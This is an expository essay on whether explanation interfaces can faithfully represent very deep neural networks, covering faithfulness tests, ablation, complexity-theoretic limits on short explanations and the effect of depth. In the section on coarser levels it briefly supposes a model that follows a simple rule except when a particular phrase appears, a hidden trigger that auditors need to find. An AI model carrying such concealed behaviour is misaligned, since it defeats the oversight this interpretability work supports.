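# Can Explanation Interfaces Faithfully Represent Very Deep Neural Networks?

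## What an explanation interface is and when it is faithful

An explanation interface is any display through which a person learns why or how an artificial intelligence (AI) model produced its output. A radiologist may see a heatmap over the part of a scan that contributed to a diagnosis. An engineer may see a diagram of internal steps, a dial or a paragraph of text. Such displays are part of explainable AI, a field that exists largely because the most capable models are neural networks. A neural network follows rules that come from training rather than from a programmer, and these rules take the form of millions or billions of numbers.

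One argument holds that explanation interfaces must fail for the largest networks because, as networks gain layers and architectural complexity, people can no longer follow their logic. No interface could then be both readable and faithful. Designers would only be able to simplify the network, or show simplified quantities that vary with something inside it. Judging this argument requires some idea of what happens inside a deep network and a definition of "faithful" that researchers can test.

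### How an input passes through a deep network

A neural network calculates its output in layers. Each unit in a layer, called a neuron, multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The weights are fixed once training ends, so activations vary only with the network's input. A network's depth is the number of layers it applies in sequence.

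Most large language models are transformers, an architecture that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Take the input "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. That vector is the start of the token's residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its output. The network then applies a series of blocks, each with two layers. The attention layer copies information from one token's stream to another's, which is how "Dallas" can affect the calculation at "is". The second layer, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, contains the neurons and works on each token's stream separately. Leaving out a rescaling step, a block that receives the stream *x* computes

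*y* = *x* + attention(*x*)

*z* = *y* + MLP(*y*)

and the next block receives *z*. After the last block the model turns the final token's vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary. If the calculation goes well, "Austin" scores highest.

Every layer adds its output to the same running total, the residual stream, so a late layer can use the output of any earlier one. One MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that by layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer, the neurons up to that point outnumber the stream's dimensions by 100 to 1, so their signals have to overlap. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, is nearly twice as deep, with 96 layers.

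Developers can print any weight or activation in the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that neural network researchers can make exact observations and repeat experiments perfectly, which few natural scientists can do. But the researchers lack an explanation of the weights and activations that a person can follow.

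### From the network to the reader

The main kinds of display are these:

- A heatmap colours the parts of an input, such as pixels or words, by a score for how much each mattered to the output.
- A surrogate rule is a simple model, such as a short decision tree, that imitates the network's outputs.
- A neuron description is a short label for whatever makes one internal unit active.
- An attribution graph is a diagram of which internal features (patterns of activation that seem to correspond to a concept) influenced which others on one input.
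- A gauge is a dial or bar for a single quantity that varies with the activations, such as an estimate of the model's uncertainty.
- A written explanation is a text about how the output came about, from the model itself or from a second model.

DARPA, the US defence research agency whose programme shaped the field, separated generating an explanation from presenting it, according to the review *Explanation User Interfaces* (Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues, 2025). *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, 2022) makes a finer distinction between the evidence taken from a model, the interpretation of that evidence, the interface and the user. For judging faithfulness, it is useful to separate four steps: a method extracts something from the model, compresses it, displays it, and a person reads it. Information can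 be lost or change its meaning at each step.

Extraction covers only part of the network. Attention weights, for example, leave out the MLPs. Extraction also involves choices that the reader seldom sees. A heatmap score measures a difference from a reference input, which might be all zeros, the average of the data or a blurred copy of the image. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the scores have meaning only relative to such choices.

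In *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* (2022), Sarkar calls explanations of predictions a form of lossy compression, because only a complete listing of parameters and activations would keep every detail. No method guarantees that the lost details are unimportant. Researchers usually base a neuron's description on the inputs that activate it most, and they score the description by how well it predicts the neuron's activity on other text. A description of something that merely tends to occur alongside the real trigger can also score well, and then fail when the data change.

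The display format adds its own assumptions. A heatmap gives each word a separate colour, so it suits a network in which each word contributes independently. It cannot show that a network responds to "not" and "good" only in combination.

The last step is the reader's interpretation. Rizzo and colleagues note that people explain behaviour by beliefs, desires and intentions, and do the same for machines. They give attention weights as an example of a natural interpretation that went wrong. Researchers widely took a large weight on a word to mean that the word was important to the output, but later experiments undermined that interpretation, even though the weights themselves were accurate. People also have limited attention for what a display contains, however accurate it is.

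### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness, which is how closely it matches what the model does or computes, from its plausibility, which is how right it seems to a person. An explanation can have either property without the other. Much later work relies on this distinction.

An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and vice versa. Suppose a developer trains a text generator on human-written explanations and attaches it to a classifier. Its sentences will sound reasonable, but nothing in the training ties them to the classifier's calculation. Now suppose an image classifier has learned to recognise huskies by the snow around them. A heatmap that highlights the snow would look wrong to most viewers, although it shows what the classifier used. Jacovi and Goldberg consider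 a plausible but unfaithful explanation potentially the worst outcome. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model made the prediction.

Asking people whether an explanation looks right therefore cannot measure its faithfulness. If they already understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users do not prove that an explanation is faithful either. In an example from Jacovi and Goldberg, heatmaps highlight random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking heatmaps and make better decisions, even though every heatmap would misrepresent the model. The example is deliberately extreme, but the same effect appears in weaker form wherever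 explanations happen to look better on correct answers.

### What a faithful explanation has to match

An explanation can match a model's outputs without matching its internal steps. Rizzo and colleagues imagine a network that distinguishes pictures of zebras and salmon. It could use anatomy (stripes or gills) or habitat (savanna or river), and both methods would give the same answers on ordinary photographs. A surrogate rule about stripes would reproduce a habitat-based network's outputs perfectly on those photographs, but the rule and the network would disagree on a picture of a zebra standing in a river.

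Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the match in outputs behavioural faithfulness. Their stricter standard, explanatory faithfulness, requires the intermediate values that an explanation gives for each layer to closely match the model's actual activations there. Matching outputs may be enough to predict the model's behaviour on familiar inputs. The stricter standard matters for unfamiliar inputs, where two mechanisms that previously agreed can produce different outputs.

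Faithfulness also depends on whether an explanation is local, covering one prediction, or global, covering the model's behaviour on all inputs. A short rule may describe quite accurately how a loan model treats one applicant and similar ones, but be badly wrong about the rest. Evidence that an explanation is faithful locally is therefore weak evidence that it is faithful globally.

Most explanations are also approximate. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation inherently loses information, so a critic can always find an input on which it deviates from the model's reasoning. They call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and propose measuring degrees of faithfulness instead, for particular models and tasks or regions of the input space. Their argument assumes that the explanation leaves something out, but for a linear regression with five weights, the list of weights is a complete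 and exact explanation. Whether a large network has a comparable explanation depends on how far its calculation can be shortened. A claim that an inexact explanation is faithful needs to state how precise the explanation is and, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi add, how that precision is measured.

### Ablation as the basic test

Researchers can check an explanation against the model by ablation, which means switching off part of the network, or replacing that part's value, and observing how the output changes. If the explanation attributes the output to certain parts, ablating them should change the output, and ablating the others should leave it roughly the same. Researchers can test a heatmap in a similar way, by erasing the highlighted words and checking whether the prediction changes.

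*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) discusses an example based on the Dallas question. Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic drew an attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku in which a "Texas" feature became active as an intermediate step towards the answer "Austin". The graph was still a hypothesis. They then suppressed the Texas feature and substituted a California feature, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas feature had played no part in the calculation, the swap would probably not have had that effect.

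Šekrst and Geld contrast this with a weaker check. A natural language autoencoder turns an activation into an English description, which is scored by how well a second network can rebuild the activation from the text. A description might read "this state fires on words like 'sorry', and it is the model deciding to soften bad news". The first half may be enough to rebuild the activation, so the second half could be false with little or no effect on the score. The score measures how well the text picks out a state, which does not require a true account of what the state does.

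Ablation needs more care than the basic idea suggests. One well-studied case is a circuit, meaning a small subset of a network's parts that supposedly performs a task, in the language model GPT-2. The task is to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". Researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and compute

(score of "Mary" − score of "John" in the ablated model) ÷ (the same difference in the full model).

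A result of 100% means that the circuit alone favours the right name as strongly as the whole model does. But Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that such results depend heavily on how the experimenter ablates. Setting an activation to zero is simple, but the activation may never be zero in normal use, so the output can change for reasons unrelated to the task. Replacing the activation with its average over many inputs, or with its value on a different sentence, keeps the model closer to normal operation. These replacements also remove less, because they preserve whatever is constant across the inputs.

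Causal scrubbing is a stricter procedure. Among other things, it requires that any part of the network supposedly irrelevant to the task can be set to any value it took on the training data without hurting performance. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), which studied networks built to be easier to interpret, found that even half of this procedure was much harder to satisfy than ablation that replaces parts' values with their averages.

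A drop in performance also needs a comparison, because removing almost any large piece of a network does some damage. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ablated a random set of parts of the same size and type as the circuit, and defined

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) ÷ accuracy of the intact model.

Across five models, circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP layers passed this test on most of six tasks. But ablating a different task's circuit reduced accuracy nearly as much as ablating the task's own circuit. With one method of finding circuits, the average difference was only 0.7 percentage points. The circuits' parts mattered to the task largely because they mattered to every task. Finer units can be more specific to a task. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), ablating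 the 0.1% of neurons most associated with language tasks in a 32-billion-parameter model cut accuracy on those tasks by 19.6 points and on other tasks by 0.4.

The absence of a drop after a single ablation is also poor evidence that a part is irrelevant, because some networks contain backup parts that take over when the main ones are off. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measured how well ablation finds these backups in GPT-2, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ablating one part at a time scored between 0.60 and 0.75, while testing each part with others also ablated scored at least 0.94.

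### Why faithfulness alone is cheap

The full trace of a network's computation on an input is an explanation that passes every test of faithfulness. It records each operation in order, with all the numbers, so it matches the output and every internal step exactly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it the "straightforward explanation" and observe that it amounts to a formal proof that the network gives this output for this input. Every neural network has such a trace, whatever its depth.

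It is almost useless to a reader. The models that Li and Subramani studied, which are small by current standards, have up to 350,208 MLP neurons. A person who read one activation per second would need about four days without a break to read the activations for a single token, before starting on the weights. Afterward, they still could not say why the model answered "Austin" and not "Houston", or what it would answer if the question named Seattle.

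Readability is just as easy to achieve by itself. "The model predicted the next word from the words before it" is short, clear and true, but it applies equally to every output the model has produced. Shortening the trace doesn't automatically help either, since a compressed computer file is shorter than the original and harder to understand. A useful explanation has to retain enough of the calculation to support predictions. One test is whether people can predict what the model will do when given an input and its explanation. Another is ablation, which removes parts named in the explanation to check whether they have the effects it describes. The difficulty for very deep networks is passing both tests with the same explanation while keeping it short enough for a person to read.

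## Why a short explanation of a complex model must leave something out

Nobody could read the full trace of a large network's computation, so designers have to shorten it. Several authors argue that every readable version will be inaccurate or incomplete, and since 2025 some have offered mathematical proofs. The central results are sound, but they apply only to explanations that would let a reader work out every output of the model, and few displays are designed to do that.

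### The argument from size

Sarkar begins with the reader. Researchers found early on, and later confirmed in several settings, that too much information overwhelms people and undermines the explanation. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, begins with the model. If a decision depends on billions of weights, an explanation can simplify, which makes it less accurate, or it can report everything, which hands the reader a copy of the network. Together they give this argument:

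1. A person can take in only a limited amount of information from an explanation.
2. The amount of information that determines a model's output grows with the model.
3. An explanation of a given form must therefore compress more as models grow.
4. An explanation that keeps everything is too large to understand, and one that drops something is inaccurate.
5. So no explanation of a large enough model is both understandable and completely accurate.

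Steps 1 to 3 come from Sarkar, and steps 4 and 5 from Yampolskiy. Sarkar adds that pictures can sometimes convey more than text for the same effort, but this only raises the limit in step 1.

A language model can contain far more information than a person can absorb. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, estimate that someone reading English day and night would get through about 4 billion bits a year. A model with 7 billion weights, which is small by current standards, takes up 56 billion bits at eight bits per weight, so reading it at that rate would take 14 years. Remembering it would be even harder. The record for reciting pi is 70,000 digits, which amounts to at most 233,000 bits.

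Yampolskiy illustrates step 4 with a mortgage lender whose network considers 100 facts about each applicant. A list of all 100 facts and all the network's weights would not help a rejected applicant. The lender might instead name the one or two most important facts, but the others also contributed, and the decision could have been different without them.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) make a similar argument against the research programme that explains networks by working out what their individual parts do. They doubt that anyone can compress a terabyte-sized model into an explanation that a person could grasp. They recommend starting with large-scale patterns in a network's activity, as scientists do with other complex systems.

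Sarkar also expects that explanations will not keep up with the growing size of models, but concludes that this is less of a problem than it seems. An employee can explain being late by saying that the bus was cancelled, and the explanation serves its purpose without describing the neurons in the employee's brain. People also benefit from models that nobody can explain, and even from models that are wrong. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe predicted the planets' movements accurately for centuries. Most uses of AI are also mundane, and studies of media recommendations and search suggestions found that people rarely wanted explanations for them.

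The point about mundane uses does not apply to medicine or criminal justice, where Sarkar agrees that explanation is essential. The bus example is more useful because it suggests that a good explanation answers a particular question rather than reproducing the process behind the behaviour.

### Measuring complexity by counting programs

Step 2 of the argument requires a measure of the information that determines a model's output. The number of weights is a poor measure because a network with a billion weights, all zero, gives the same output for every input, and one sentence describes it completely.

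Kolmogorov complexity avoids this problem. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function *f*, written K(*f*), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes *f* on every input. Changing the programming language changes K(*f*) by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between the two languages. No general procedure can calculate K(*f*), but we can count how many functions have short programs.

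Suppose a display has room for 16,000 bits, or about a page of text (2,000 characters at eight bits each). There are fewer than 2^16,001 different texts of up to that length, so whatever code the writer and reader agree on, these texts can describe fewer than 2^16,001 functions. A small lending model might receive 20 yes-or-no facts about an applicant and answer yes or no. There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible combinations of facts, and a function can assign either answer to each, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible functions. Texts of up to a page can exactly describe fewer than one in 2^1,032,575 of them.

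Tolerating errors hardly helps if the function has no pattern. If a coin toss decided the function's answer for each combination, any given page would match about half the answers. Some pages would do better by luck, but there are too few pages for any to do much better. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on chance deviations from an expected value, the probability that at least one page would be right about more than 57.5% of the combinations is below 1 in 2^1,000.

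Yampolskiy uses the same kind of counting argument. There are 2^*N* strings of *N* bits and only 2^*N* − 1 shorter ones, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. This proves that some decisions have no shorter exact explanation, but not that any particular trained network makes such decisions. Yampolskiy also objects that an AI limited to decisions it can explain would sometimes have to pass over the best decision.

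### Rao's theorems

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) develops the counting argument into a general theory in which a model *f* and its explanation *g* are both functions that take the same inputs and return outputs. A surrogate rule fits that definition, but a heatmap doesn't because it can't return a prediction for a new input.

Rao defines the explanation error function as

ε_*f*(*k*) = the smallest error E(*f*, *g*) of any explanation *g* with K(*g*) ≤ *k*

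where *k* is the most complexity the reader can handle. The error E can be the largest difference between *f* and *g* on any input, or the average difference over the inputs that occur in use. Allowing more complexity never increases ε_*f*(*k*), and the error reaches zero by the time *k* equals K(*f*), because the model can then serve as its own explanation.

The main result, the complexity gap theorem, is that an explanation *g* significantly simpler than the model *f* must differ from it on at least one input. Let K(*f*) be the length of the shortest program that computes *f*, and suppose that *g* has a program shorter than K(*f*) but matches *f* on every input. Then *g*'s program also computes *f*, which contradicts the definition of K(*f*).

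The theorem is correct, but it guarantees only that the explanation and the model differ on at least one input. It does not limit how small or rare the differences are. Rao's follow-up theorem shows that the worst-case error is at least the smallest mistake possible on a single input. For a yes-or-no model, this guarantees a wrong answer on only one input, however much more complex the model is than the explanation.

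Suppose the lending model follows a one-line rule except for 2,000 scattered combinations of facts, which share no pattern. Listing the exceptions takes about 21,000 bits, so no page can describe the model exactly. The one-line rule still matches the model on about 99.8% of the combinations. If no real applicant has any of the exceptional combinations, the rule's average error in use is zero. This contradicts Rao's claim that simpler explanations always have a positive average error, even when some inputs never occur.

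Rao also generalises the coin-toss example to random functions. For almost every yes-or-no function of *n* binary inputs, any sufficiently short explanation gets at least a quarter of the answers wrong. Rao states this for explanations of up to nearly 2^*n* bits, but the proof supports it only up to about 0.18 × 2^*n*. The claim is false at slightly greater lengths, because known methods of lossy compression can get three quarters of the answers right with about 0.19 × 2^*n* bits. When *n* is 20, a single page is far shorter than even 0.18 × 2^*n* bits.

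For smooth models, whose output changes by at most *L* times the change in the input, Rao describes a simple method that builds an explanation by dividing the space of inputs into small cells and recording one output for each. With *d* inputs and an allowed error of δ, the number of cells grows roughly as (*L*/δ)^*d*. If *L*/δ is 10, two inputs need about 100 cells and 20 inputs need about 10^20. Rao concludes that models with many inputs are especially hard to explain, but this count applies to only one method, and others may produce shorter explanations. Rao also gives a matching lower limit for every smooth function. This limit cannot be right as stated, because a model that always returns 0.5 is smooth and a single number explains it. A similar limit may hold for the most irregular smooth functions.

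Another theorem gives a more favorable result for data that fill only a small part of the space. If each data point consists of 1,000 measurements but the points always lie close to a ten-dimensional surface, the exponent is ten rather than 1,000.

### The regulatory theorem

Rao concludes that no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible explanation error at the same time. Regulators would have to limit the complexity of models, accept a stated amount of error, or give up on explanations that people can understand.

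The proof requires the error to become non-negligible as a model's complexity outgrows what people can handle. Rao cites the bound on worst-case error to support this step, but that bound doesn't grow as the gap between the model's complexity and human capacity widens. The lending model with scattered exceptions is too complex to describe exactly on a page, yet a one-line rule describes it with an error rate of 0.2%. The impossibility therefore holds if "negligible" means no error on any input, or if the model behaves like a random function. It does not hold in general if a small average error counts as negligible.

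Rao also suggests that Article 13 of the EU's AI Act may contain a contradiction, because it requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output while remaining accurate. But the theorem conflicts only with a requirement to supply a short function that reproduces all of a system's outputs, and helping someone interpret an output is a much weaker requirement. These objections don't undermine Rao's practical advice that a rule about explanations should state how complex they may be, how much error it permits, and what purpose and inputs they are for.

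### Suzuki and Wang's inequality

A bad model can have a short and complete explanation, such as "it always answers yes". Suzuki and Wang therefore include the model's performance. For an input *x* and a correct output *y*, they prove that

−log Q(*y* | *x*) + ℓ + 2 log(ℓ + 1) ≥ C(*y* | *x*) + *c*

With logarithms to base 2, every term is in bits:

- Q(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives to the correct output. Its negative logarithm is the log perplexity, which is 0 if the model is certain of *y* and 10 if it gives *y* a probability of 1 in 1,024.
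- ℓ is the length of a completely faithful explanation for this input. "Completely faithful" means that a fixed program can use the explanation to calculate the model's output probabilities to any desired precision.
- C(*y* | *x*) is the conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces *y* when given *x*.
- *c* is a constant that does not depend on the model, the input or the output.

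The inequality also holds on average over the inputs and correct outputs that occur in use. Expected log perplexity plus expected explanation length, with its small logarithmic term, is then at least the expected conditional complexity plus *c*.

The proof turns an explanation into a program. Anyone who has a completely faithful explanation can calculate the model's probabilities and use them to encode *y* in about −log Q(*y* | *x*) bits, because a good code gives likely outputs short codewords. The explanation and the encoded output are together enough to produce *y*, so their combined length cannot be less than that of the shortest program that does so. The logarithmic term covers the bits that mark where the explanation ends and the encoded output begins.

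Suzuki and Wang conclude that if a model performs well on a complex task, an explanation of it cannot be both short enough to interpret and completely faithful. They recommend giving up complete faithfulness and explaining the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use.

The strength of the inequality depends on the length of the output. For example, the answer to the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas is "Austin", which has six characters, or 48 bits. A program can print it, so C(*y* | *x*) is at most 48 bits plus a small constant. Even if the model is certain of the answer, an explanation about as long as the word "Austin" would satisfy the inequality. For a yes-or-no decision, the complexity is about one bit plus a constant. The constant *c* weakens the bound further, because in the proof it is negative and includes three times the length of the program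 that interprets explanations. For short answers, the right-hand side may be below zero, in which case the inequality doesn't rule out any explanation.

The inequality can require longer explanations for longer outputs, but never much longer than the outputs themselves. A 500-word answer takes up about 24,000 bits, so the inequality could require an explanation of at most about a page and a half. Suzuki and Wang add that a global explanation must be at least as long as the longest local one, but this minimum is still short for a model that gives only short answers.

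Treating a long list of questions as one input and the list of answers as one output gives a much stronger bound. For example, a model that has memorised a directory of a million unrelated ten-digit phone numbers answers every question correctly, and no short program produces all the answers. A complete explanation needs about 33 million bits, or roughly 2,000 pages. But one sentence explains how the model works: it finds the name in a stored directory and returns the number next to it. The rest of the 2,000 pages would only list the phone numbers.

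A short program can also be hard to understand. *Explanation* (2023) defines an explanation as a program and its data that are together shorter than what they explain. It gives the example of a weather forecasting program and its sensor readings, which meet the definition even though nobody can trace the calculation step by step. To address this, it proposes ranking explanations by speed as well as length. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that they left out running time, and they treat shortness as necessary but not sufficient for interpretability. Their result does not cover nearly faithful explanations, which they leave for future work.

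### The hidden cost of short explanations

Some explanations seem to avoid these limits by being local or approximate. *Verifiable Explanations Cannot Be Much Smaller Than the Behavior They Explain*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that such explanations often seem shorter only because part of their length goes uncounted. It considers explanations that must take inputs, produce outputs and let a reader verify them without access to the original model. The length of such an explanation includes everything needed to apply and check it.

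An explanation made of local rules also needs a selector, which determines which rule applies to each input. The selector's length is easy to overlook. Suppose a lender explains its model with 500 short rules, each covering some of the applicants. If the assignment of applicants to rules follows no pattern, the selector needs about nine bits per applicant, while listing the decisions themselves would take one bit per applicant. The rules save space only if a simple test, such as whether the applicant is self-employed, determines which one applies.

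Corrections also add to the length of an explanation. A rule that is right for 99% of a million applicants leaves 10,000 errors. If the errors have nothing in common, listing them takes about 81,000 bits, or five pages, even if the rule itself fits on one line. Adapters, which translate between the model's inputs and outputs and the terms of the explanation, add further length. A box labelled "Texas" in an attribution graph takes up one word, but using it on a new input requires a procedure for calculating that feature, which may involve thousands of numbers.

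The proof starts from a finite record of inputs and outputs. Any exact and verifiable package can be converted into a program that reproduces the record, so the package cannot be much smaller than the shortest such program. This result is close to Rao's gap theorem, but it counts every component toward the package's size. The paper's experiments on a variety of models showed large gaps between apparent and full size.

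It is easy to leave out part of an explanation's length, as Rao's own theorem on local explanations does. The theorem states that the complexity of explaining a smooth model near one input grows only logarithmically with the size of the neighbourhood. This is right for a very small neighbourhood, where a single number is accurate enough. For a larger one, Rao's program divides the neighbourhood into cells and returns a suitable output for each, but the count of the program's length leaves out the bits that store those outputs.

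How much an explanation must include depends partly on whether it has to work without the original model. An auditor who wants to replace a model with something readable has to include the selector and the corrections. A doctor using a diagnostic system normally sees the model's output on the same screen as the explanation, so the explanation doesn't need to reproduce the diagnosis. It only needs to give true and useful information about how the model reached it.

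### Why trained networks are not random functions

The most discouraging calculations concern functions without any pattern, and trained networks are very different from these. The language model with 56 billion bits of weights could not store an arbitrary yes-or-no function of even 36 binary inputs, because a table of the function's answers would take 69 billion bits. Yet the model accepts inputs of thousands of words, so it can compute only a tiny and highly structured fraction of all the functions on such inputs.

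Training further narrows the range of functions a network might compute. If coin tosses determined a function's answers, its answers on one set of inputs would reveal nothing about its answers on others. A network that performs well on new data must therefore have picked up regularities that the old and new data share. It may also be less complex than its number of weights suggests. Sarkar mentions the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network likely contains a much smaller one that could match its performance if trained alone.

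Theoretical work also suggests why learning might favour simple functions. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) relates the smallest weights a network needs for a task to the length of the shortest program for that task. Part of the proof constructs a transformer that applies the same layers repeatedly and runs a program stored in its weights. The common practice of penalising large weights during training would then also favour short programs. But ordinary training may not find the smallest weights that work, so this is at most a tendency.

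A large language model still cannot be fully described on one page, because it can state far more unrelated facts than a page could list. The gap theorem therefore applies to it, and every one-page imitation will differ from it somewhere. Nobody can calculate the size of the gap for a particular network. Finding a shorter program for the network gives an upper limit on its complexity, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

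### What a partial explanation can still say

An explanation can be incomplete and still entirely true, although step 4 of the argument treats any omission as an inaccuracy. If the developer of the lending model with 20 inputs establishes that five of them never affect the decision, one sentence can say so, and it will be true of every applicant. That sentence reduces the number of functions the model could be computing from 2^1,048,576 to 2^32,768. This is far from enough to identify the function, but it may be exactly what a regulator wants to know if one of the five inputs is the applicant's sex.

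Such a statement is not an explanation in Rao's sense, because it doesn't predict outputs. It fits the broader definition in *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025), where a model, or part of one, is explainable if someone can give a verifiable hypothesis for its behaviour. The verification can be a proof or an experiment, if the intended audience accepts the method. Showing that an input never matters to a large network can be very difficult, but the length theorems don't address the difficulty of checking.

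In Yampolskiy's mortgage example, an explanation could omit 98 facts and still be accurate. Suppose the network simply added up a score and approved anyone above zero. If an applicant's income and savings contributed +10, and the other 98 facts could never subtract more than 8 in total, income and savings would fully account for the approval. If the other facts could subtract 12, the same explanation would be misleading. Real networks combine their inputs in more complicated ways. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) acknowledges that exact reasons for one prediction can be too long to follow, and *Provably efficient succinct and precise explanations* points out that they can be far longer than reasons that allow a 1% error.

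In another of Yampolskiy's examples, a chess program sacrifices its queen. It could justify the move by showing that it forces checkmate in 12 moves. That would prove the move correct without showing how the program found it, which is enough for a player who wants to know whether the sacrifice works. But Yampolskiy worries that such proofs can become too long for anyone to check.

### Choosing a coarser level

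Sarkar compares explanations to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe many aspects of how fluids move without representing the particles that make up a fluid. An engineer who wants to know the force on a wing is better off with these equations than with the position of every molecule. Knowing every weight and activation in a network may likewise be unnecessary, because weights and activations can be at the wrong level of abstraction.

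In the theorems, choosing a coarser level means explaining a different function. Suppose a model writes a letter to each loan applicant. The function from applications to the exact wording is very complex, but the function from applications to "approved" or "rejected" may be simple enough to state in full. The gap theorem applies to each function separately, so a short and exact explanation of the decisions is possible even if none exists for the letters. Watson and Floridi's *The explanation game* includes this choice in a formal framework, in which imaginary players ask and answer questions at different levels of abstraction and look for the best trade-offs between accuracy, simplicity and relevance. Theorems about length and error alone have no counterpart to relevance.

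The comparison with fluids has limits. The fluid equations work because the behaviour of enormous numbers of molecules averages out, and they fail for very thin gases, where it does not. Experiments are needed to tell whether the parts of a network average out in a similar way. A coarse description can also miss rare behaviour that matters. For example, a model might follow a simple rule except when a particular phrase appears in its input. The rule's average error would be tiny, but the exception could be what a safety auditor most needs to find.

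In *What Is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2021) apply four established accounts of scientific explanation to neural networks, including explanation by general laws and by causes, and find that all four work as they do for other phenomena. They argue that complexity can make an explanation harder to understand but doesn't stop it from being an explanation. They treat interpretation as a further step that turns an explanation into one people understand better, though the new explanation may be partial or approximate.

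This answers the claim that complex networks are unexplainable in principle, but by this standard even the full trace counts as an explanation. The standard is less useful to an interface designer, who needs an explanation that people can understand.

These results also don't depend on depth. K(*f*) is a property of the function, so two networks that compute the same function have the same complexity, even if one has three layers and the other 300. A deep network can compute something simple, such as whether the number of ones among 20 inputs is odd, by updating a running answer one input at a time. A shallow network with about a million neurons in one layer can store a table of 1,048,576 coin tosses. Showing that very deep networks are too complex to explain therefore requires separate evidence about what extra layers add.

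## What adding layers does to a network's complexity

Extra layers allow a network to compute some functions with far fewer units than a shallow network would need. An explanation that lists every case can therefore grow exponentially with depth, but one that describes the network's steps grows much more slowly. Trained networks also seem to use only a small part of the complexity that depth makes possible.

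### Linear regions

Most of the theory about depth concerns networks that use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. This function leaves a neuron's sum unchanged if it is positive and turns it into zero if it is negative, so each neuron is either on or off. As long as no neuron switches, the network's output is a fixed weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. A set of inputs on which the network computes one such function is called a linear region.

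Inside a linear region, the network is as easy to explain as a linear regression, so a complete explanation could list every region with its weights. The length of that list depends on the number of regions.

If a network takes a single number as input and has one hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output), each neuron switches at one point on the number line, so *m* neurons create at most *m* + 1 regions. In a deeper network, a neuron in the second layer can switch once inside every region the first layer created.

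### The tent map

Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, used a simple function to show how much difference this makes. The tent map rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0:

*m*(*x*) = 2*x* if 0 ≤ *x* ≤ 1/2

*m*(*x*) = 2 − 2*x* if 1/2 < *x* ≤ 1

For inputs between 0 and 1, two ReLU units compute it:

*m*(*x*) = 2 ReLU(*x*) − 4 ReLU(*x* − 1/2)

The second unit is off when *x* is below 1/2, so the output is 2*x*. When *x* is above 1/2, the unit is on and subtracts 4*x* − 2, which leaves 2 − 2*x*.

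The output also lies between 0 and 1, so another copy of the layer can take it as input. As *x* goes from 0 to 1, the first layer's output rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so the second layer traces out two complete tents. Each further layer doubles the number of tents, and *L* layers produce 2^*L* linear pieces. Twenty layers, with 40 units in total, produce 1,048,576 pieces. A single hidden layer would need about a million units to produce as many. This is because adding two functions together at most adds their numbers of pieces, whereas feeding one into the other can multiply them.

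Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, proved a more general result that also covers approximations. In one case, a network with 16,008 layers and 24,012 units computes a function that no ReLU network with up to 20 layers and a million units can approximate with an average error below 1/64. A decision tree with 2^8,000 nodes would do no better, so a surrogate tree small enough to read would approximate such a function poorly.

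### A million cases or one sentence

A list of the 20-layer tent network's linear pieces would fill more than 10,000 pages at 100 pieces per page. But "apply the tent map 20 times" is also a complete and exact explanation, and a person can use it. For an input of 0.3, the successive values are 0.6, 0.8, 0.4, 0.8, 0.4 and so on, and the twentieth is 0.8. A 40-layer network has over a trillion pieces, but the only change to the short explanation is that 20 becomes 40.

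A formula from Telgarsky gives an even quicker method, which involves multiplying the input by 2^19, dropping the whole-number part, and applying the tent map once. For an input of 0.3, these steps give 157,286.4, 0.4 and 0.8. The method is behaviourally faithful because it always gives the right output, but it fails Ayonrinde and Jaburi's stricter standard because the network never computes those intermediate values.

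A short explanation does not make the network's behaviour easy to see, because changing the input by about a millionth can move the output from 0 to 1. A local explanation based on the slope at one input, such as some heatmaps, would hold for only about a millionth of the interval.

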